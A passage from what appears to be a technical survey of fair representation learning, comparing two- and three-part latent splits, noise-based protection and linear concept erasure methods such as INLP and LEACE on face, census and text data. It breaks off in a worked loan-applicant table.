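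On CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity photographs, the task was to predict heavy makeup, and the sensitive attributes were being male, being chubby and wearing glasses. Across three groups and twelve two-attribute subgroups, neither the flexibly fair VAE nor β-VAE was consistently better. For men without glasses, the flexibly fair VAE was more accurate than β-VAE at every parity gap, but for people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses, none of its solutions had a small gap. The discriminator did not scale to these images, so a different, biased estimate of total correlation had to replace it.

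In the CelebA experiment, the later predictors received random draws of u. When Creager and colleagues supplied the encoder's means instead, accuracy rose but the parity gaps became much worse. This matters for anyone who plans to reuse such vectors, because the noise in the draws had obscured some of the information about S.

### What unlabelled data cannot determine

Researchers studying disentanglement more broadly had hoped to separate the causes of variation without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can do this for arbitrary data. If independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), with d ≥ 2, generate the data, then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate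 of z.

With two normal factors, a rotation is enough. Let z₁ determine how masculine a face looks and z₂ the lighting, both independent standard normals, and define

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The new pair are also independent standard normals, so their total correlation is still zero. A decoder that first reverses the rotation produces the same images from them, so reconstruction is equally good. But a user who drops z₁′ to remove information about sex is left with z₂′, whose correlation with z₁ is 0.71. The theorem shows that the same problem arises for distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones.

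The proof does not rule out that the structure of real images, together with a suitable architecture, might favour the right coordinates. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained 12,600 models, using six unsupervised methods on seven image collections, with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts each. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest. A good setting found on one dataset with one score did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in only 54.9% of trials when both the dataset and the score were changed. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

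The study also found that, for most methods, a heavier penalty reduced the total correlation of the random draws but increased that of the encoder means, which people usually reuse. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises covariance between the means.

Better-separated representations may still help with fairness. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, examined this for the same 12,600 models, in a setting where S is unobserved and independent of Y. Predictions can be unfair even in that setting. Suppose Y and S are independent coin flips, and an image shows a mark whenever at least one is 1. A marked image has Y = 1 with probability ⅔, so the most accurate prediction is 1 for marked images and 0 for the others. Everyone with S = 1 then gets a positive prediction, compared with half of those with S = 0.

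The researchers measured unfairness as the average distance between the overall distribution of predictions and the distribution for a fixed value of S. It reached 15% to 25% on five of the seven collections. Higher values on five of the six disentanglement scores were associated with lower unfairness on every collection. Part of the reason was that disentangled representations also allowed more accurate predictions. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the relationship weakened, and for several scores it disappeared on some collections. They caution that the correlations depend on which models they included.

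A user without labels for S can't compute the scores, because they require labels for the underlying factors. Locatello and colleagues instead tried choosing the representation with the most accurate predictor of Y, and this choice was fairer than a random one 84.2% of the time. The method is much less promising for the loan applicants, because group membership helps to predict repayment, so choosing for accuracy can favour representations that reveal it.

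Creager and colleagues respond to the impossibility theorem by pointing out that labels for S are often available in fairness problems. In the rotation example, z₁ predicts sex better than z₁′ does, so the two solutions no longer have the same loss once the loss includes this prediction. The labels also need to distinguish less than in full disentanglement, because only the boundary between u and v matters and the coordinates within u can stay mixed. This is a good answer for labelled attributes. But an attribute that wasn't labelled during training has no coordinate to drop, so one representation can serve many attributes, as promised, only if they are on a list fixed in advance. Labels also don't resolve the conflict between correlated attributes.

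### Orthogonal codes without a decoder

Sarhan and colleagues use labels for both S and Y and drop the decoder. A shared network feeds two branches, one producing a code for the task and the other a code for S. They train a separate classifier on each code, and the loss for predicting S does not update the shared layers. The orthogonal means and the push towards a uniform output described in the previous section are meant to keep S out of the task code.

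Two of the tests used photographs of objects. In CIFAR-10, the task was to tell living from non-living things, and the "sensitive attribute" was which of ten kinds of object the picture showed. A new classifier recovered the kind from the task code 19.1% of the time, against 23.4% for a model without protection, and task accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 97.3%. In CIFAR-100, which has 20 broad categories of five kinds each, recovery of the kind fell from 30.7% to 14.5%, and task accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7%.

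These figures are close to the accuracy of someone who knew only the model's prediction of the task label and guessed among the kinds in that category, which would be about 19.4% on CIFAR-10 and 14.1% on CIFAR-100. The classifier therefore found hardly anything in the task code beyond the task label, although a stronger one might have.

On the Adult census data, a classifier predicted sex from the task code with 68.3% accuracy, slightly above the 67% it would get by always guessing the larger group. The other methods scored between 65.5% and 67.7%. But a VAE with no protection scored 66%, so this test hardly distinguishes a protected representation from an unprotected one.

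Sarhan and colleagues also removed parts of the loss one at a time. Adding a second branch to predict S, with no constraint between the codes, reduced leakage from the task code on three of the five datasets. This supports the idea that some sensitive information will move out of the task code when the representation has a separate part for it. Adding either the orthogonal means or the uniform-output term alone usually gave no noticeable further improvement. Adding both did, except on CIFAR-10, where the orthogonal means worked better without the uniform-output term.

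### FairSplit: a learned mask

In the methods so far, the designer decides in advance how many coordinates each part has. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, let training decide. Their encoder produces an ordinary vector z of, say, 512 coordinates, and a mask b of zeros and ones assigns each coordinate to one side:

u = b ⊙ z and v = (1 − b) ⊙ z,

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The classifier for Y receives only u.

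A compression loss pulls u towards the average of each person's task class and v towards the average of their sensitive group:

L_comp = λ_f Σ_i ‖b ⊙ (z_i − μ_y(i))‖² + λ_s Σ_i ‖(1 − b) ⊙ (z_i − ν_s(i))‖².

Here μ_y(i) is the average representation of people with the same task label as person i, and ν_s(i) the average for people with the same S. For a fixed encoder and equal weights, the best mask has a simple formula. Let V_y be the variation of coordinate j within task classes and V_s its variation within sensitive groups. Minimising b_j² V_y + (1 − b_j)² V_s gives

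b_j = V_s / (V_y + V_s),

which the program averages over recent batches and rounds to 0 or 1. A coordinate therefore goes into u if the task label accounts for more of its variation than S does.

Among the loan applicants, a coordinate that records repayment has V_y = 0 and goes into u, and one that records the group has V_s = 0 and goes into v. Their sum has equal variation of both kinds and falls exactly on the threshold, but it fits well in neither part. Proposals for a third, shared part are meant to address this problem. The mask also misses the spread code, in which S changes a coordinate's spread but not its average.

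A second loss has to deal with dependence that the mask misses:

L_reg = ρ_f HSIC(u, S) − ρ_s HSIC(v, S).

Its two terms have opposite signs, so training lowers the dependence of u on S and raises the dependence of v on S. The dependence measure uses a Gaussian kernel on the representations. The program alternates between taking a gradient step on the encoder and classifier with the mask fixed and updating the mask with the encoder fixed.

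#### What the parity bound covers

Shkabrii and colleagues prove a limit on how far the average scores of any two groups can differ. Let h = Wu be the scores that a linear classifier computes for the K task classes before it chooses one. Then for any groups g and g′,

‖E[h | S = g] − E[h | S = g′]‖ ≤ c B √(K d) √HSIC(u, S).

B is the largest absolute weight in W, and d is the number of coordinates in u. The constant c is at most √2/p_min, where p_min is the population share of the smallest group. HSIC here has linear kernels, so it is the sum of the squared covariances between the coordinates of u and the group indicators.

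The proof has three steps.

1. The covariance between h and membership of group g equals p_g times the difference between that group's average score and the overall average. Small covariances therefore force the group averages together, though less tightly for small groups.
2. Because the classifier is linear, the covariance of its scores with S is W times the covariance of u with S.
3. W has only K × d weights that act on u, each at most B in size, so it can enlarge the covariance by a factor of at most B√(Kd).

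The second step fails for a nonlinear classifier, which can use other differences between groups even when their averages of u are the same. In the experiments, a nonlinear probe could still recover S from u.

Even with a linear classifier, the theorem limits average scores, not the share of people who get a positive decision. For the spread code, both sides of the inequality are zero, yet a threshold of 0.5 on z gives a positive decision to half of group A and nobody in group B. A Gaussian HSIC of zero in the whole population would rule this out, but finite training does not reach zero.

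For the trained models, the bound was 2.0 times the actual difference in average scores on Adult and 2.4 times on CelebA, but 14.3 times on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants whose smallest group made up 5% of the people. Reducing a representation's size does not by itself make it fair, although the factor √d suggests that a smaller u should be fairer. When Shkabrii and colleagues shrank the embedding of an ordinary classifier on Adult from 512 coordinates to 32, its parity gap rose from 17.5 to 19.8 points. They conclude that the gain comes from the split combined with the HSIC terms.

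#### How much the split adds

The main test of the split used CelebA, with "attractive" as Y and sex as S. Average precision measures how well the classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| Variant | Average precision | Parity gap (points) | Coordinates the classifier uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 84.5 | 52.8 | 512 |
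| HSIC penalty on the whole embedding | 80.7 | 26.6 | 512 |
| Mask, but no losses on the sensitive part | 80.1 | 22.2 | 391 |
| Full FairSplit | 80.4 | 18.3 | 334 |

The HSIC penalty accounts for most of the improvement and nearly all of the lost precision. Going from the penalty alone to the full split reduced the gap by another 8.3 points and precision by only 0.3 points. When Shkabrii and colleagues removed the penalty on u and kept everything else, the gap returned to 51.7. The split therefore seems useful alongside a dependence penalty but is a poor substitute for it. However, the table compares each variant at a single setting, and a heavier HSIC weight also lowers the gap, so comparing the variants across many weights would better test what the split contributes.

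The fall in average precision from 84.5 to 80.4 partly reflects how the settings were chosen. The chosen configuration had the smallest parity gap among those that kept at least 95% of the unprotected model's average precision on validation data, and 95% of 84.5 is 80.3. Some loss was also unavoidable, because the "attractive" label is 40 points more common for one sex than for the other, and predictions with a much smaller gap have to contain errors. The gap in equalized odds (the sum of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates) fell from 75.0 to 5.2, so most of the remaining 18.3-point parity gap comes from the difference in base rates rather than from different treatment of people with the same label.

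Methods without a split came fairly close to FairSplit. DiffMCDP, which directly penalises differences between the groups' predictions, reached a gap of 20.4 with a precision of 80.6, and its results varied by about 2.4 points between runs. FairSplit's advantage was clearer in equalized odds on Adult, where its gap was 8.3, compared with 18.2 for the unprotected model and more than 25 for every other fairness method.

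Its parity gap on Adult was 1.0 point at the usual threshold of 0.5 but 19.8 points at the worst threshold, because most scores lay in a narrow range below 0.5. Someone who reused the scores with a lower threshold could therefore make much less equal decisions.

The results for reuse on another task are encouraging. Shkabrii and colleagues put a small trainable network on top of CLIP, a frozen pretrained image model, and learned the split while predicting high cheekbones. They then trained a new linear classifier on u, without labels for S, to predict whether a person was young. Its parity gap was 9.1 points, compared with 21.4 for the same procedure without FairSplit, but its average precision was also lower, at 93.1 compared with 96.5.

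The full embedding still contains S by design. If the attribute must stay private, Shkabrii and colleagues advise protecting the model's parameters, because anyone who can run the encoder can also compute v.

### FairNVT: a noisy sensitive part

Creager and colleagues had suggested noise as an alternative to dropping v, and Tang and colleagues built FairNVT around this option. FairNVT keeps a large pretrained transformer frozen and adds two sets of small trainable layers, one producing a task embedding and the other a sensitive embedding. It limits the length of the sensitive embedding to a constant C, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation Cσ to each coordinate, and joins the result to the task embedding. The task classifier receives both, during training and afterwards. The loss includes the classifier's parity gap as well as the cosine and HSIC penalties.

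For predicting smiles on CelebA, with sex as S, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 93.1%, and the parity gap fell from 16.4 to 9.1 points. Tang and colleagues added the components in stages. A single task embedding with the parity loss had a gap of 11.1. Adding a sensitive embedding raised it to 14.4, the cosine and HSIC penalties lowered it to 12.3, and the noise lowered it to 9.1. A sensitive part can thus make predictions less fair if the classifier uses it. FairSplit avoids this risk by withholding v from the classifier. For predicting big noses, with age as S, the complete system had a gap of 22.9, slightly worse than the 22.2 of the single embedding with the parity loss.

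The noise also gives less protection than the first attacks suggested. An attacker who saw the joined vector guessed sex correctly 52.1% of the time, close to chance. An attacker who saw only the task embedding was correct 68.3% of the time. Since the joined vector contains the whole task embedding, an attacker could do at least that well by ignoring the noisy coordinates. When Tang and colleagues averaged 50 noisy versions of each person's sensitive embedding, which cancels most of the noise, accuracy rose to 92.5%. A user could do the same by sending repeated requests to a service that draws new noise each time. Tang and colleagues also warn that the task embedding may not be reliable as a debiased representation for other tasks, so FairNVT loses much of the reuse that made a split attractive.

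## The view that overlapping information needs a third part

A moustache in a photograph helps a model guess a person's sex, and may also help it guess whether people will find the face attractive. A two-part split has no good place for this information. Putting it in the non-sensitive part u leaks sex, while putting it in the sensitive part v hides it from a task predictor that reads only u. *FADES* (Jang and Wang, 2024) uses this example to argue that a clean two-part split is possible only if the task label Y and the sensitive attribute S are independent and no feature is relevant to both.

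Correlated labels cause a conflict even without such a feature, just as correlated sensitive attributes do in Creager and colleagues' autoencoder. If u determines Y exactly and v determines S exactly, then

I(u; v) ≥ I(Y; S).

For the loan applicants, u and v must therefore share at least 0.029 bits.

Träuble and colleagues (2021) had already encountered a version of this problem in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*. Locatello and colleagues had trained their 12,600 models on images whose factors varied independently. Träuble and colleagues introduced correlations between factors and found that the learned coordinates reflected them. They could correct a trained model with a small number of labels.

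Park, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Disentangled Representation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification via Fairness-aware Information Alignment*, found that Creager and colleagues' autoencoder put task information in the sensitive part of the representation and sensitive information in the non-sensitive part. They used CelebA, with "attractive" as Y and sex as S. The sensitive part predicted attractiveness with 67.4% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for the non-sensitive part, and the non-sensitive part predicted sex with 69.1% accuracy.

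### A shared part for the loan applicants

The proposed remedy is a third, shared part w. In the loan example, w could be "+" for 100 of the 300 people in group A who repay, "−" for 100 of the 300 in group B who don't, and 0 for everyone else. The 800 people with w = 0 include exactly 200 for each combination of group and repayment, so group and repayment are unrelated among them. For these people, u records repayment and v records the group. For the other 200, w determines both group and repayment, and u and v are set by coin flips.

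The three parts are now independent of one another, u and w together determine repayment, and v and w together determine the group. The conflict in training is gone, but the predictor's trade-off remains. If it uses only u, it approves 250 people in each group and is right about 900 of the 1,000, the same result as with the quota code. If it also uses w, it is right about everyone but has a parity gap of 20 points.

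These conditions also don't determine how much belongs in w. Setting w = Y and leaving u empty would satisfy them (with a suitable v), but a predictor that read only u would then be useless. In the example above, w gives 0.2 bits of information about repayment, although repayment and group share only 0.029 bits. Each method therefore needs a rule for limiting w, because "the overlap" is not a fixed quantity that an encoder could extract.

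### Park and colleagues' three-part autoencoder

Park and colleagues give u, v and w 20 coordinates each. They keep the reconstruction term and the total-correlation penalty of earlier autoencoders and add a "decorrelation loss" with four classifiers. Two predict Y from u and S from v, and the encoder learns to raise their accuracy. The other two are adversaries that predict S from u and Y from v, and the encoder learns to lower their accuracy. No term rewards putting information about Y or S into w. Overlapping information is penalized in u and v, but the decoder needs it to reconstruct the face, so it tends to end up in w.

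After training, Park and colleagues freeze the encoder and discard v. They add a single layer that re-encodes w, and train it against another adversary to remove information about S. The final predictor takes the sum of u and this filtered version of w as input.

They added the components in stages, again using attractiveness and sex. The equalized-odds gap here is the average of the differences in true-positive and true-negative rates.

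| Variant | Accuracy (%) | Equalized-odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Creager and colleagues' two-part autoencoder | 62.2 | 16.6 |
| Two parts with the decorrelation loss | 64.1 | 5.7 |
| Three parts, predictor reads u | 60.3 | 2.1 |
| Three parts, predictor reads u and w | 67.1 | 20.8 |
| Three parts, predictor reads u and filtered w | 64.1 | 4.9 |

As Park and colleagues hoped, filtering keeps more than half of the accuracy that w adds, while the gap rises by only 2.8 points. But two parts with the decorrelation loss reached the same accuracy with a gap of 5.7 points, so the third part and its filter narrowed the gap by only 0.8 points. Most of the gain over Creager and colleagues' method came from the decorrelation loss. Park and colleagues report the fairest result for each method and no variation between runs, so the 0.8-point difference could easily be noise.

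The shared part also seems to have absorbed more than the overlap, since it predicted each label better than the part meant to hold that label. It predicted attractiveness with 67.2% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for u, and sex with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for v.

On UTKFace, another set of face photographs, the gaps were small but accuracy was low. Park and colleagues made sex strongly correlated with the task label in the training images and balanced the test images. For predicting whether someone was under 35, the gap was 2.9 points, compared with 29.8 for an ordinary VAE. Accuracy was 54.1%, while guessing would get 50%, and predictions this close to chance leave little room for differences between groups. Predicting ethnicity went somewhat better, with a gap of 1.1 points and an accuracy of 60.3%.

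A shared part also makes a representation harder to reuse. Creager and colleagues could train their encoder without task labels, but the three-part methods all need Y during training because what counts as "shared" depends on Y. Someone who later wants to predict something else may need a different division.

### FADES: dependence that remains once the shared part is known

Jang and Wang let the training classifiers read the shared part. One predicts Y from u and w, and another predicts S from v and w. (A fourth part holds background details that matter only for reconstruction.) If Ŷ is the predicted task label, the central penalty is

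I(Ŷ; S | w) = H(Ŷ | w) − H(Ŷ | S, w),

where H is the remaining uncertainty, together with a matching term for the predicted S and the true Y. The penalty is zero if, among people with the same w, the prediction is unrelated to S.

The program estimates it by exchanging parts between people:

1. It combines one person's w with the u of every person in the batch and averages the predicted probabilities. This gives the distribution of Ŷ given w.
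2. It repeats the calculation using only the u of people in one group, which gives the distribution of Ŷ given S and w.
3. If the two averages differ, u contains information about S that affects the prediction, and the encoder's update reduces the difference.

The exchange is valid only if u and w are independent, which a total-correlation penalty is supposed to ensure. Information that predicts both labels raises the loss if it is in u but not if it is in w, so training moves it to w.

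Without a limit, w could hold everything about Y and S, and the penalty would be zero. Jang and Wang therefore add a term, with weight β, that rewards uncertainty in predictions from w alone. On UTKFace, fairness was best at about β = 0.5 and worsened above that. They attribute the decline to the heavier weight forcing the overlapping information back into u and v.

At test time, a new predictor takes only u as input. FADES showed its clearest gain on UTKFace, where the task was to predict whether a person was over 35 and S was sex. Its equalized-odds gap was 5.7 points, compared with 20.7 for GVAE, a split that relies on adversaries and has no shared part. Accuracy was 80.2% for FADES and 81.9% for GVAE. On CelebA, with smiling as Y, FADES and GVAE were almost equally accurate (91.8% and 91.9%), and their gaps were 3.2 and 4.9 points. On Adult, Creager and colleagues' two-part autoencoder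 had a smaller equalized-odds gap than FADES (6.3 points against 9.6) but was less accurate (80.2% against 84.5%).

Jang and Wang conclude that u leaks no sensitive information, but their predictors using u had parity gaps of 12.5 points on CelebA and 16.2 on Adult. These gaps would not occur if u were independent of the sensitive attribute.

They also looked at what w contains by replacing parts of one face's representation with those of another and decoding the result. Replacing both v and w added make-up or a moustache, which replacing v alone did not, so w holds visible features related to sex. But make-up and moustaches have little to do with the task of recognising smiling, which suggests that w again held more than the overlap.

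### CAD-VAE and its two opposing losses

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAD-VAE*, keep the same four parts but replace the exchange between people in the main penalty. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in the published version of *CAD-VAE*, explain that estimates from a single batch make training unstable. Two opponent classifiers predict Y from v and S from u, and the encoder learns to make their outputs as uncertain as possible:

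L_CMI = −[H(Ŷ | v) + H(Ŝ | u)].

Ma and colleagues call this direct minimisation of the conditional mutual information, but w no longer appears in the formula. Their derivation requires −H(Ŷ | v, w) to be small. They instead minimise −H(Ŷ | v), which is only a lower bound on that quantity, so making it small does not guarantee that −H(Ŷ | v, w) is small. The resulting method is close to Sarhan and colleagues' adversary with uniform outputs.

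A second, "relevance" loss is

L_LRI = −[I(Ŷ; Y | w) + I(Ŝ; S | w)].

The formula only discourages putting information in w, although Ma and colleagues say it makes w capture the shared information and nothing else. It reaches its best value when w is empty, because u then supplies everything about Y and v everything about S. In the three-part loan code, each term is 0.8 bits but could be 1 bit if w were empty. Shared information enters w because the opponents drive it out of u and v, so how much enters depends on the weights of two opposing losses.

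Ma and colleagues' experiments with these weights on CelebA fit this reading. Increasing either weight improved both accuracy and fairness at first. Beyond a weight of 5 on the first loss or 60 on the second, accuracy fell while the fairness gap continued to shrink, so no one setting was best for both. Both losses seem necessary. On FACET images, accuracy for the worst-served group was 70.0% with both losses, 20.4% without L_CMI and 24.0% without L_LRI.

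As in FADES, the final predictor reads only u. For smiling on CelebA, Ma and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.9%, an equalized-odds gap of 2.1 points and a parity gap of 6.5 in the 2026 version. (The 2025 version had 92.3%, 2.1 and 11.2.)

Their test on coloured digits supports the case for a shared part more directly, because it varies the strength of the correlation. Most training images of a given digit have the same colour, and the test images have random colours. When 70% of the training images had their digit's usual colour, CAD-VAE recognised 98.4% of digits and Creager and colleagues' autoencoder 95.2%. At 95%, CAD-VAE recognised 86.7%, FADES 78.2% and Creager and colleagues' autoencoder 74.4%. CAD-VAE's advantage grew with the correlation, as the argument implies. Still, a digit's shape and colour are easy to tell apart, so the test covers correlated labels but not features like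 the moustache.

Predicting attractiveness on CelebA is closer to the moustache case, and the results are much weaker. Ma and colleagues report an accuracy of 77.3%, an equalized-odds gap of 26.8 points and a parity gap of 29.0. FADES did worse, with gaps of 30.8 and 34.6. *Constructing Fair Latent Space for Intersection of Fairness and Explainability* (Joo, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses no shared part. Its method attaches an invertible network to a pretrained image model, divides the network's output between Y and S, and pulls together the representations of people with the same task label but different S. For the same two labels, it reached an equalized-odds gap of 5.9 and a parity gap of 25.5, with 75.2% accuracy. The image models differ, so these results are not a fair comparison of the designs, but they make it hard to argue that strongly correlated labels require a third part.

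### Adding shared directions one at a time

The linear version of the idea gives the user explicit control over the shared part. Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*, start from finished vectors Z and use sufficient dimension reduction, which looks for a few directions in Z that contain everything Z can contribute to predicting a label. They find one set of directions for Y and another for S, and treat directions in both as shared.

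To estimate the k shared directions φ₁, …, φ_k, they compute a matrix M_Y that summarises how Z relates to Y, a matrix M_S that does the same for S, and the covariance matrix Σ of Z. The leading eigenvectors of a problem based on the product M_Y Σ M_S give the shared directions, ordered by how strongly they bear on both labels. They then project all the directions for S out of Z and look for directions that still predict Y, which form the columns of a matrix B. The predictor receives P⁽ᵐ⁾Z, where

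P⁽ᵐ⁾ = BBᵀ + φ₁φ₁ᵀ + … + φ_mφ_mᵀ.

With m = 0 it gets no shared directions, and with m = k it gets all of them.

If f*(Z) is the best prediction of Y from the whole of Z, the squared error of the best predictor that sees only P⁽ᵐ⁾Z is

E[Var(f*(Z) | P⁽ᵐ⁾Z)] + σ²,

where σ² is noise that no predictor could remove. Shi and colleagues prove that the first term never increases with m. The reason is simple: the best predictor can always ignore an additional direction.

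They have no such proof for the fairness gap, which does not have to grow at every step. If group A scores higher on one shared direction and group B on another, adding the second can offset the first. In their simulation, with ten coordinates and six shared directions, adding directions lowered the prediction error but widened the difference in error between the groups, on average over 30 repetitions. The same pattern appeared when they added a nonlinear term that violated the method's assumptions.

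Shi and colleagues also state that predictions are independent of S when m = 0. This doesn't follow in general. Suppose one coordinate records sex exactly and another records height. Predicting sex requires only the first, so the procedure removes it. Height remains if it helps to predict Y, and predictions that use it can still depend on sex. Deleting the sensitive column from a dataset has the same problem. The statement does hold if the removed directions are independent of everything that remains.

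For real data, they choose the m that gives the fairest version among those that keep at least 95% of the original accuracy on validation data. On Adult, with sex as S, the largest difference between the groups' positive rates at any threshold fell from 35.1 to 10.5 points. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%, which is only 91% of the original and not much better than the roughly 75% from predicting a low income for everyone. On Bank, where the task is to predict whether a client will open a deposit and S is whether the client is over or under 25, the difference fell from 26.3 to 10.6 points, while accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 89.7%.

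An earlier linear method, SUP, removes the directions for S without trying to preserve those for Y. Its accuracy was 70.5% on Adult and 70.8% on Bank, so protecting the task directions appears to help a great deal. But SUP is a weak baseline on Bank, where about 88% of clients don't open a deposit and always predicting that outcome would be much more accurate.

### Whether the final predictor may read the shared part

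When FADES and CAD-VAE withhold w, their final predictor receives only u, as in a two-part split. Any advantage must come from how the third part changes u during training. To recover useful information from w, a designer has to pass some of it to the predictor, either with a filter like Park and colleagues' or by choosing m as in the linear method.

How much of the overlapping information to release depends on the purpose. If a bank wants parity among the loan applicants, it must withhold w and accept the 50 wrongful refusals in group A. It can use w if it wants equalized odds instead, but must accept the 20-point gap in approvals. Anyone who has to keep group membership private can't release w.

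The training losses also don't depend on whether the reason for an overlap is good or bad. A record of missed payments and a postcode may both correlate with repayment and with group membership, and training could put both in w. A lender might regard the first as legitimate evidence and the second as a proxy for the group. To treat them differently, the lender would need something other than their correlations with Y and S to tell them apart.

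## The view that the attribute should be removed afterwards: linear erasure

Most of the methods so far train an encoder, or at least some new layers, using labels for S. They don't help a hospital or bank that gets its embeddings from a large model it can't retrain. Concept erasure leaves the model unchanged and edits the embeddings instead. It applies one fixed map r to every Z, and later predictors receive r(Z). Labels for S are needed on a sample of records to fit the map, but not to apply it to a new person. The basic methods don't use task labels at all.

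The other attraction of linear erasure is that it can be proved to work against attackers who use only linear predictors. All such attackers fail under a simple condition, and there is a formula for meeting it.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows for two groups:

1. Train a linear probe to predict S. It scores each vector by wᵀz, where w is the probe's weight vector.
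2. Remove the component of every vector along w, replacing z with z − w(wᵀz)/‖w‖². The probe now gives everyone the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing.

Each round of INLP removes one dimension. To use the method with an existing classifier, one freezes the network, erases S from the inputs to its last layer, and refits only that layer.

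Ravfogel and colleagues tested linear erasure on the embeddings of words that lean strongly male or female. After 35 rounds of erasure, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions left accuracy at 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, such as "woman" minus "man", left it at 80.7%. Evidently people can't list all the directions that carry gender.

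They also ran 300 rounds on short biographies embedded by the language model BERT, with sex as S and profession as Y. The typical gap in true-positive rates between the sexes fell from 18.4 to 9.5 points, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

INLP reduced accuracy more when S and Y were strongly correlated. In one test, the task was to classify tweets as happy or sad, and S was whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, INLP reduced accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, it reduced accuracy from 84% to 67%. Some of that drop came from losing a shortcut, since dialect alone would predict sentiment 80% of the time. But 67% is well below the 75% in the balanced case, which suggests that INLP removed real information about sentiment too.

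### Linear guardedness and equal averages

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, made the probes unnecessary. They supplied the proof that linear guardedness amounts to equal group averages.

If the group averages are equal, no linear predictor of the attribute can beat the best constant guess under a convex loss, such as log-loss. Convexity means that the loss at an average score is never higher than the average of the losses, so replacing each person's score with their group's average score can't increase the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear and the group averages are equal, this replacement gives everyone the same score, which is a constant guess.

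For the converse, start with a logistic predictor that ignores Z and gives everyone the probability p, the share of people with S = 1. The gradient of its log-loss with respect to the weights on Z is

E[(p − S)Z] = −Cov(Z, S).

If the group averages differ, this is not zero, and a small change in the weights beats the constant guess.

The theorem applies to convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. In the spread code from the loan example, logistic regression learns to ignore Z, yet the linear rule "guess A if z is above 0.5" is correct for 750 of the 1,000 applicants.

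### The LEACE map

Let δ be the difference between the two groups' averages. A linear map makes the averages equal if and only if it sends δ to zero, and many maps do. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposes Mean Projection, which removes each vector's component along δ. On word embeddings, this single projection gave linear protection comparable to 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

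LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the map that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance between Z and r(Z). If μ is the average of Z and Σ its covariance matrix, then for two groups

r(z) = z − δ [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The numerator δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) is, up to scale, the best least-squares prediction of S from z. LEACE uses the whole vector z to estimate how strongly it is associated with one group, then subtracts the corresponding multiple of δ. This reduces the difference between the group averages from δ to δ − δ = 0.

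Take two centred features with covariance matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and suppose the groups' averages differ only in the first feature, so δ points along (1, 0). Then

Σ⁻¹ = ⅓ [[2, −1], [−1, 2]],

so the fraction in the formula, multiplied by δ, comes to (x₁ − x₂/2, 0), and

r(x₁, x₂) = (x₂/2, x₂).

Mean Projection would give (0, x₂). Both discard x₁, but LEACE replaces it with x₂/2, the best linear guess of x₁ from x₂. This is harmless because x₂ has no covariance with S. The average squared change is

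E[(x₁ − x₂/2)²] = 2 − 1 + ½ = 1.5

for LEACE and E[x₁²] = 2 for Mean Projection.

The same argument applies in general. Each new coordinate must be a linear combination of the old ones that has zero covariance with S, and LEACE replaces each old coordinate with the closest such combination. Because it does this for each coordinate separately, the same map is best however one weights the coordinates.

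LEACE's smaller change to the representations does less damage in practice. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, working from first to last because erasing at one layer changes the input of the next. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an orthogonal projection that gives the same linear guarantee. Some rise is expected because a language model needs parts of speech, but the difference between LEACE and SAL must come from damage to other information. In BERT, LEACE erased 18 part-of-speech tags by removing 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and a linear probe could still predict the tags better than guessing.

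On the biographies, LEACE reduced the gap in true-positive rates from 19.8 to 8.4 points and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 15.8 points, with an accuracy of 78.1%. Anyone who shares embeddings should expect a gap closer to 15.8 points than to 8.4, because each recipient will fit their own classifier.

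### Kumar and colleagues' criticism of trained probes

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe is a poor guide to what should be removed. Their main result covers the best case for a probe, where separate features represent S and Y, and the features for S predict it perfectly. A probe that maximises its margin (the distance from its boundary to the nearest record) will still use the features for Y if they help to separate the records nearest the boundary.

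Suppose Z contains a group feature and a repayment feature for the loan applicants:

| Applicants | Number | Group feature | Repayment feature | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repay | 300 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −6 |
| A, don't repay | 200 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 9 |
| B, repay | 200 | −2 | 1 | −4 | −9 |
| B, don't repay | 300 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 6 |

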